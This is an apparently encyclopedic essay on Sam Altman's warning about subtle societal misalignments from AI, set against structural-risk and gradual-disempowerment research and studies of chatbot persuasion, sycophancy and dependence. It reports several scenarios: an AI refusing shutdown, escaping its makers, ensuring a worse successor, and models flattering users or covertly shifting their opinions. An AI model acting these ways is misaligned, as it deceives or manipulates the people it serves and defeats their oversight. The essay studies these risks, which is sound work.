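# Sam Altman's warning about "very subtle societal misalignments" from AI

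## What Altman said in Dubai and how he later explained it

On 13 February 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase "very subtle societal misalignments" to describe how artificial intelligence might do great harm without anyone meaning it to. He was speaking by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai, a meeting of political and business leaders from around the world. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence, interviewed him. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot's success had made Altman the public face of the new technology.

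Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Engineers use the word misalignment for machines, but Altman's phrase applies it to a society. Three other terms help in following what he said in Dubai and since. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people cannot stop. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most intellectual work.

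### The answer in Dubai

The remark came near the end of a conversation of about twenty minutes. Al Olama asked what Altman feared most about the spread of AI, what kept him up at night, and what made him most optimistic. The fullest record of the reply is ET Now's *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024), a video of the interview that now has a machine-made transcript. "The keep up at night is easy," Altman began. "It's all of the sci-fi stuff." He called science-fiction writers "a very smart bunch" who had found many creative ways for AI to go wrong. He found most of their scenarios "comical" but could easily imagine things really going wrong in some of them. He was not very interested in killer robots walking down the street and "much more interested" in "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems are simply present in society and, "through no particular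 ill intention, things just go horribly wrong". As for optimism, he said he believed things would go "tremendously right".

Software makes mistakes in transcribing speech, so the wording should be checked against a second source. Gambrell (2024), in *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make artificial intelligence dangerous*, quoted the same passage for the Associated Press. He wrote that the robots walk "on" the street where the transcript has "down", and he left out Altman's many uses of "like". The words about societal misalignments are otherwise identical.

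Gambrell's quotation opens with Altman saying that there are "some things in there" that could really go wrong, but leaves out the context showing that "there" means science fiction. The article's first sentence presents the societal misalignments themselves as the dangers that keep Altman awake. Other reporters shortened the answer further. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'very subtle societal misalignments' with AI*, Nagpaul (2024) wrote for *Fortune* that, by Altman's account, AI software could take society by storm if international rules were inadequate and nobody addressed the misalignments. Altman had talked about international rules and called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but about five minutes earlier and in reply to a different question. In *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience*, van Zyl (2024) reported in the Gulf press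 that Altman had indicated he did not believe killer robots would walk the streets, but Altman made no such forecast. ET Now's summary of its video describes him as calling societal misalignments "more dangerous" than killer robots.

Altman's full answer was less definite than any of these versions. He said that science fiction in general keeps him awake, and that the subtle misalignments are the part that interests him more. Since the question was about fear, he may have meant "worried" when he said "interested", and the reporters evidently understood it that way. But he did not say whether subtle misalignments were more likely than rogue AI or would be worse, so anyone who cites the Dubai remark as proof that he had dismissed rogue AI is relying on the headlines.

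He also did not define the phrase, give an example or describe a mechanism. Al Olama did not ask him to, and the next question was about what teenagers should study. Elsewhere in the interview, Altman compared the AI of the day to the first mobile phones with black-and-white screens and said that it had not yet changed the world as much as OpenAI would like. He was therefore probably thinking of systems more capable and more widely used than those of early 2024. A workable reading of the phrase is that society drifts away from what people want because of how they use AI, without anyone intending it. This is close to what researchers call structural risk and gradual disempowerment, two accounts of how AI could do harm through incentives and institutions with no single culprit.

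### What he added in 2025

Altman came closest to defining the phrase in *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay that does not use it. He described solving the alignment problem as getting AI systems to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This is broader than the usual meaning of alignment, which concerns the intentions of whoever is responsible for a system. His example of misalignment was the social media feed. He wrote that feed algorithms are very good at keeping a person scrolling because they understand short-term preferences and exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term ones.

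A feed that keeps people scrolling may be doing exactly what its owner built it to do, which makes it aligned in the usual sense but misaligned by Altman's wider standard. By that standard, a society could fill up with AI products that all work as designed and still end up somewhere its members do not want to be. The fault in each product need not be large. Altman wrote in the same essay that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of damage.

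Altman gave his most detailed account in Washington on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. Rob Blackwell of the financial firm IntraFi mentioned decades of science fiction about murderous AI and asked him, as Al Olama had, what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman named three "scary categories". The first he described was misuse, in which an enemy of the United States gets superintelligence before others can defend themselves and uses it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or empty the financial system. Another was loss of control, which he compared to a film in which the AI refuses to let anyone switch it off. He ranked it below misuse but said it would be a very grave concern if it happened.

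In the remaining category, models "kind of accidentally take over the world" without ever waking up or rebelling. The AI becomes so ingrained in society, and so much smarter than people, that people have to rely on it without understanding what it is doing. "Even without a drop of malevolence from anyone," Altman said, society can "veer in a sort of strange direction".

He used chess to explain the process. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a human and a machine playing together were stronger than either alone for two or three months, according to Altman. The machine would offer ten moves and the human would pick the best. Then the machines improved so much that the human partner no longer understood the position and only made the play worse. If the same thing happens with decisions in general, overruling the AI will usually be a mistake, and it will be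 sensible to stop doing it.

His short-term example was emotional over-reliance, OpenAI's term for something he said the company was already seeing and studying. Some young people, he said, feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything that is going on, and then do whatever it says. He called this "really common". He thought there was something "bad and dangerous" about people collectively deciding to live as an AI tells them, even if ChatGPT gave far better advice than any human therapist.

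For the longer term, he imagined a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of "ChatGPT-7", a future model, and cannot understand it either. He said he might also find that he could not run OpenAI better than the model could, and hand the company over to it. Each such choice "might be the right decision in any individual case", he said, but together they would mean that society had handed a large share of its decision-making to a system that keeps changing in ways people do not fully understand. This is the strongest part of his explanation, because it shows how reasonable choices could add up to a bad result. It also makes the harm hard to identify, because if the president's decisions really are better, a critic has to explain what the country has lost, and Altman offered little beyond the feeling that something is wrong.

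In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that September, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Altman said he lost most sleep over "the very small decisions" OpenAI makes about how a model behaves, because a slight change reaches hundreds of millions of people. He worried less about getting the big moral questions wrong. Later he spoke of "unknown unknowns" and gave what he called a silly example. Language models have a recognisable rhythm and diction and may overuse em dashes, and he had noticed people picking up the habit, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. He did not think this mattered in itself, but it showed him that enough people talking to the same model can change behaviour across a society.

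The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman on 17 October 2025 for the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). They had been discussing reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions, which Altman called "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". He then said that most people who think about AI safety worry either about bad people using AI or about an AI that deliberately takes over. He said people talked very little about an accidental takeover, which he found "much scarier and more interesting". In that scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which learns from the world as it goes and, without intending to, "just subtly convinces you of something". Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

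In both these later remarks and the Dubai answer, the systems are already out in society, nobody means harm, and the change is hard to see. The wording is similar too, with "very subtle" and "much more interested" in 2024, and "subtly" and "more interesting" in 2025. It is reasonable to conclude that Altman was describing the same broad worry. But nothing in the Dubai interview shows that he already had dependence on advice, mass persuasion, or the spread of a writing style in mind. The match is also inexact because in Dubai he introduced the subtle misalignments while talking about scenarios that were easy to imagine, but at the Federal Reserve he said the accidental takeover was harder to imagine than misuse or loss of control.

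The 2025 explanations also describe two different processes. In the stories about the president and the young people, people knowingly consult an AI and choose to follow its advice. In the stories about persuasion and em dashes, a model changes how people think or write without their noticing. Either process can happen without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, someone who never asks an AI what to do may still have picked up opinions from a chatbot.

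Altman has not been consistent about whether AI reduces people's agency. When Carlson suggested that an AI wiser than people would displace them from the centre of the world, Altman replied, "I don't think it'll diminish our sense of agency," according to The Singju Post. He argued that people already consider ChatGPT smarter than themselves at almost everything, yet are "still making decisions" about what to ask and what to ignore. Seven weeks earlier he had told the bankers about young people who could not make decisions without it. Altman did not distinguish a sense of agency from actual agency, and his claim that people are still deciding is about what they do. That makes it hard to reconcile the two statements by saying that people may feel in charge while they defer more and more.

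In July, Altman gave handing OpenAI over to a model as one example of how society might lose its way, but in October he told Cowen that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He allowed that he might stay on for public appearances while the AI made the decisions, and he thought the change would be good for society. Perhaps he believes that one company can safely do what a whole society cannot. But in July he described a society-wide handover as made up of individual decisions like this one, each defensible on its own.

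### Two dangers in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Altman was grouping his fears about AI differently. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development of the most advanced models. Altman responded with a long post on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman named "two ways AI progress could go very badly". People could lose control of AI, or AI could place enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country. Altman wrote that a "narrow middle path" lay between them.

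Altman had changed his mind about the second danger. A year earlier, he had told Carlson that he used to worry a lot about concentrated power, but that things no longer seemed to be heading that way because so many people were using chatbots and becoming more capable. He was worried again by April 2026, when he warned in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that a good outcome was "not guaranteed" and immediately raised the question of whether power would be held by a few.

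The accidental takeover, which Altman had found scarier than misuse or rebellion eleven months before, no longer had its own heading. Part of it now appeared under concentrated power, in a changed form. Altman now feared that someone would use a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". He had described a similar result to Cowen, in which one model persuaded a whole population, but in that version nobody intended it.

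The measures he proposed in September also had little to do with slow drift. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman wanted alignment and safety techniques to stay ahead of growing capabilities, and that he welcomed independent auditors. He disclosed that OpenAI now prepares "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe, before major runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such checks may well catch a model that deceives its makers, but they would not flag the adviser in his story about the president, because it gives excellent advice and harms no one who follows it.

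Altman's statements in November suggest that he now treated the gradual danger as a form of loss of control. At the start of the month he wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. Ceding control means giving it up, so loss of control now included a handover that people agree to as well as a machine's revolt. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said that humanity must preserve "individual agency" along with control over its own future. Altman said in an accompanying statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. Landymore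 (2026) quoted that statement in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, with some sarcasm about who was building the technology.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) singles out a telling sentence from the post, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This generalizes the president's predicament, in which the system is aligned and works properly but people still cannot steer it. Altman thus kept the gradual danger but treated it as a form of loss of control, or at least the part of it that depends on superintelligence. A cap on superintelligence would not help a teenager who cannot choose a course of action without asking a chatbot, or stop the way people write and think from slowly converging.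 Altman had described both problems as effects of the ordinary models of 2025.

Between the two posts, in October 2026, Altman was asked how OpenAI's approach to safety differed from Anthropic's. He told Politico that, unlike some of the stricter people in AI safety, his company believed "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for "people having the agency". TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* describes the exchange. He would not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including "a serious loss of control to AI". By bad things he meant major hacks, scams and other misuse. He expected the good uses to outweigh these by orders of magnitude while society worked out how to be resilient. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, paraphrased the message as "suck it up, so you can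 make us rich and powerful".

Marcus's complaint is about who benefits and who is harmed. Altman's comment is also hard to reconcile with his warning in Dubai. People learn to defend themselves against hacks and scams because the victims notice and complain, but a truly subtle misalignment produces few complaints. The young people Altman described to the bankers were using the freedom he defended to Politico. He has not said whether he counts harm from subtle misalignments among the bad things the world should accept or the catastrophes it should refuse.

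## How the idea compares with structural risk and gradual disempowerment

### Structural risk

The idea that AI could do great harm without being misused or malfunctioning was five years old when Altman spoke in Dubai. In 2019, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI for institutional support, so some people at the company probably knew the argument, though Altman did not mention it in Dubai.

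Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the First World War. On one well-known but still disputed interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a series of defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested imagining how the risk would change if one person or organisation had behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user lowers the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer lowers the risk of an accident, but a structural risk changes little. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

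Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

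Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind, where he co-wrote a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). The paper defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. It leaves these risks out of the plan on the grounds that they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

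Altman's Dubai remark fits the category of structural risk fairly well. He excluded misuse by ruling out ill intention, but he did not exclude accidents, since a society full of faulty systems could also go wrong without anyone intending it. Calling his worry structural therefore depends on his 2025 explanations, in which he described two mechanisms.

### Shared influence and delegation

Altman described to Cowen a mechanism in which one model talks to a very large number of people and nudges them all the same way. Suppose 10,000 people each consult a different adviser about an election, and each adviser pushes the client's opinion five points to the left or right at random. The pushes nearly cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves by about a twentieth of a point. If all 10,000 instead consult one model that leans five points to the left, the average moves by five points, a hundred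 times as far, even though no individual is pushed harder. Competing models would reduce this effect only to the extent that their slants differed, and models trained on much the same text may lean the same way.

Shared influence is only partly structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because the company that makes the model could remove the slant by changing one product, provided it knew the slant was there. Years of slight persuasion also don't fit Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes, which is reserved for short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with accidents and misuse. Shared influence is perhaps best understood as a small fault in one product that becomes serious because so many people use it.

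Delegation, the build-up of sensible handovers in Altman's story about the president, is fully structural because one person who refuses to take part changes very little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people start out making all of a society's important decisions and each year hand a tenth of those they still make to AI. Their share after *t* years is 0.9 to the power *t*, or 59% after five years, about 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. The yearly loss shrinks from ten percentage points in the first year to just under four in the tenth, so the change gets harder to notice. Real decisions vary in importance and are hard to count, and no society would hand them over at a constant rate, but the example shows how people could give up most of their control without ever taking a step that looked large.

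### The delegation argument, premise by premise

A falling share of decisions is not yet a disaster. To get from sensible handovers to a society that people have lost for good, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI advice becomes better than human judgement on most important matters.
2. Competition rewards those who follow the advice and punishes those who do not.
3. People cease to understand the advice, so they cannot check it.
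4. Institutions stop depending on people and lose a reason to serve them.
5. The process is hard to reverse.

Altman states premises 1 and 3 in his story about the president. He put that case to the bankers as a "what if", but in the Conversations with Tyler interview he said that an AI running OpenAI much better than he does "clearly will happen someday". His chess example makes premise 1 look simpler than it is, because chess players agree on what counts as winning, while voters disagree about what counts as a good decision. A model's advice to a president can therefore be better only by somebody's standard, and whoever sets that standard keeps a good deal of control.

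Altman does not mention competition in his account of the accidental takeover, although he had brought it up earlier in the same conversation. According to the Federal Reserve transcript, he recalled someone telling him that a business that didn't adopt AI might cease to exist, because an ordinary bank could not compete with a new one that used AI for everything. He told the story to explain why financial firms had adopted OpenAI's products sooner than he expected. Including competition would have made his warning much stronger, because without it a president or chief executive who dislikes depending on a model can decline to do so.

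Altman doesn't state premise 4 either, and some of what he said counts against it. He told the bankers that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he would not want to entrust his health to it without a human doctor involved. He also said chess has never been more popular, even though machines play it far better than people. He told Cowen there was almost no chance of a future in which AI does everything and nobody's life has meaning, though he thought the social contract might have to change significantly. Institutions will keep needing human doctors and officials if people keep insisting on them.

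Altman also did not tell the bankers that the process would be hard to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI alone does not meet that condition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not treat an individual's deference to AI as inherently a problem, but counts it as disempowering if, for example, it distorts the person's picture of reality or leads to value judgements that are not authentically their own. A president who follows excellent advice but could stop doing so has lost less than Altman's story implies.

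### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), published six months before Altman spoke to the bankers, contains an argument with all five premises. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Like Altman, Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies. They use it to mean how well any system, whether software or an economy, satisfies what people want.

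"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the question of why large institutions serve people even tolerably well. Part of its answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions have always needed human work and thought, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

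People influence the economy through their wages and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI can do nearly all of that work, workers will lose this income. A firm that insists on close human supervision will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and people will stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Total output could keep growing throughout.

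Culture has also depended on people to survive. Some ideas and customs spread because they help those who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now write, select and pass on cultural material, so a harmful belief might last without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

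States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that an obedient automated force would remove. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to the public. The comparison is only suggestive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which shows that good institutions can survive when a government finds other sources of money.

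Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not rescue people from a failing economy, because harm can spread between the economy, culture and the state as easily as help can. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still eat, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. If the state also polices culture to protect people from manipulation by AI, it gains power over what they think of the state.

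Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might end in human extinction, if AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy. The step from lost influence to extinction is the paper's most speculative claim, because every attempt at correction would have to fail.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had published a related account a year earlier. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects in one sudden event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass critical thresholds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario as a combination of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights that together wear down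 a society until it collapses. Several of these harms involve misuse, and people would notice many of them. In the milder versions of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, crime may fall and public services improve while people lose influence. These versions are much closer to what Altman called subtle.

These researchers differ from Altman mainly in having a theory of what drives the change, where he expressed a worry about where it leads. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the change to incentives, which would keep driving it even if every AI system did as its owner asked. They also argue that people could not undo the outcome, whereas Altman left the end point vague. Their account can also explain how private habits might add up to wider change. *Who's in Charge?* describes teams of people and AI that win out because they are more efficient, even though their work expresses values that people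 working alone would not have chosen.

The difference affects the remedy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposed solving alignment and then making superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked how a society that spread power this way would avoid gradual disempowerment. The question is fair, because wide access prevents one company or government from holding all the power but gives everyone the same reason to delegate to AI.

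### Whether people would resist

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Their scenarios, he said, contain only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow or reverse it. There are many historical examples of negative feedback. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison models' training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less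 likely.

The invented numbers from earlier show how much his objection matters. If people still pass a tenth of their remaining decisions to AI every year but also take back a tenth of those AI has been making, the human share never falls below half. Premise 5 is in effect the claim that people take back almost none of these decisions, or that they take back a smaller share as AI spreads.

Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote before Jedlička, give reasons to think resistance would weaken. A firm or country that resists AI gives up its advantages and becomes poorer and weaker than its rivals. Automation also weakens strikes, which work when employers need workers, and revolts, which succeed partly because soldiers change sides. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a government which suppresses a revolt may entrench the existing order, and that events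 could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

This reply is convincing about the later stages of the process but much less so about the beginning, when people still have jobs, votes and the power to disrupt. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic procedures, though they expect measures that only limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Jedlička is therefore too harsh in treating their scenario as nearly automatic, but he is right that they say little about how political conflict would unfold.

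His objection also has less force against Altman's version. The Luddites knew what they were losing, but someone who gets better advice from a model than from any human has no obvious grievance, and a society of such people may never organise. Jedlička's best answer is the psychological theory of reactance, which predicts that people will try to win back a freedom they value when they feel it is threatened. However, the theory doesn't apply to people who feel no threat.

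### Whether other dangers are more urgent

Many people who study AI risk would reverse Altman's order and put deliberate takeover by AI ahead of accidental takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine an AI that escapes its makers, releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps build the next, until a badly misaligned one makes sure its successor is worse. If either is roughly right, AI may take over before human influence has time to erode slowly. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected on similar grounds to Altman's example of the social media feed. Lifland was most concerned that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with any goal at all, whereas a feed at least pursues the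 short-term goal its owner gave it.

To people who regard autonomous weapons as a present danger, Altman dismissed a real military technology as science fiction when he set aside killer robots in Dubai. His contrast between killer robots and subtle misalignments is also weaker than it sounds, because competition can push well-meaning governments towards such weapons. A state could hand over decisions about killing for the same reason that a bank hands over decisions about loans, which is to keep up with rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that America would do so only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

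These dangers can coexist. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, calls the families of bad outcomes he describes "non-mutually-exclusive." He cannot rule out a takeover, but he thinks it less likely than he once might have because of how current models fail. They cut corners or misread instructions, but they do not usually pretend to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If AI turns out badly, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of many problems, none of them catastrophic alone. The dangers could also make one another worse, since an AI that people already relied on to run their institutions would need to seize less to take over.

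These dangers can exist at the same time, but that leaves open which deserves the most money and attention, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting the best models to a few trusted companies might make misuse or a model's escape less likely. Barak worries that such restrictions would concentrate power and reduce competition among AI providers. The restrictions would also leave more people taking advice from the same few models, so the models' slants would be less likely to cancel out.

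## Whether the harm is happening, and whether nobody intends it

### Speech and opinion

The best evidence that one chatbot can change a whole population concerns vocabulary. In September 2025 Altman looked at a Reddit thread full of praise for an OpenAI product and assumed bots had written it, although he knew the product was doing well. One explanation he gave was that "real people have picked up quirks of LLM-speak", the style of large language models (Lake, 2025, *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*).

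Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested this on podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), a study they have since extended to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 episodes, keeping only unscripted conversation to exclude people reading out a chatbot's text. They estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose use had previously followed the same trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

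An experiment with 496 people suggests how the words spread. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to say, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

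This is very close to what Altman described, but the later data are less alarming. "Delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Use of other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", has stayed high. Words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not become rarer, so the study doesn't show that speech is getting more uniform. It also covers only English-language podcasters, at a time when most chatbot users were using a single model.

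Opinions matter more than vocabulary, and the evidence about them comes from experiments in which researchers introduced the bias. In two of these, with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. A survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that participants were often unaware of the influence.

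*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on open persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale of agreement. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points. In a follow-up on one model a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

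Altman told Cowen that someone had once warned him never to believe he was immune to propaganda, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet". Hackenburg and colleagues found little support for the idea that each person has a particular argument that works on them. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to its persuasive effect, while packing the conversation with factual claims added much more. A model therefore doesn't need a different argument for each person, which weakens the hope that slants will cancel out. The claims were also less accurate in the most persuasive conditions, where about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

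### Cowen's objection

Cowen's reply that a professor finds people pretty hard to persuade looks too confident given a nine-point shift in nine minutes, but it has some merit. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot. Attitudes to candidates also seem to move less than attitudes to policies. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in an American experiment with more than 2,000 people, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Nature Asia (2025) points out that those participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effect would carry over to a real campaign.

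People can also guard against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a short warning beforehand helped participants resist a model that was trying to change their minds. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to convince when it argued against misconceptions about economics. Both defences rely on suspicion, but in Altman's scenario the model isn't trying to persuade anyone, and users have no particular reason to be suspicious.

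Cowen's own habits point to a different weakness in his reply. People who are hard to argue out of their views may still be easy to advise on matters where they have no opinion. Earlier in the Conversations with Tyler interview, he told Altman that he and his wife had used GPT-5 to find every hotel but the first, and almost every meal, on a summer trip through France and Spain. He had no opinion about the hotels to begin with, so he didn't need persuading. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of decision. Its 407 participants were given a fictional situation they knew nothing about, and an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. They were more inclined to follow the assistant than the expert, and the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that knew nothing about them.

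### Advice and dependence

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people often can't tell when an AI assistant's advice is bad, so following it can harm them. In two experiments, the second with 144 psychology students, AI assistants argued for both true and false claims and were equally convincing either way. Participants learned to rely less on unhelpful assistants when they found out after each round whether the assistant had been right, but without that feedback they kept trusting an assistant that had repeatedly misled them. A chess player soon finds out that a move was bad, but someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice may never find out whether it was a mistake.

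People defer to AI fairly often, even on a simple task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer from an AI with a built-in bias. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about a third of the time.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, makes bad advice pleasant to hear and therefore harder to recognise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 people, two of which are described in detail in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. In one, 800 people discussed a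 real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. It also compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved better after talking to a friend, who might have flattered them too. Its most useful finding is that participants preferred the model that gave them worse advice.

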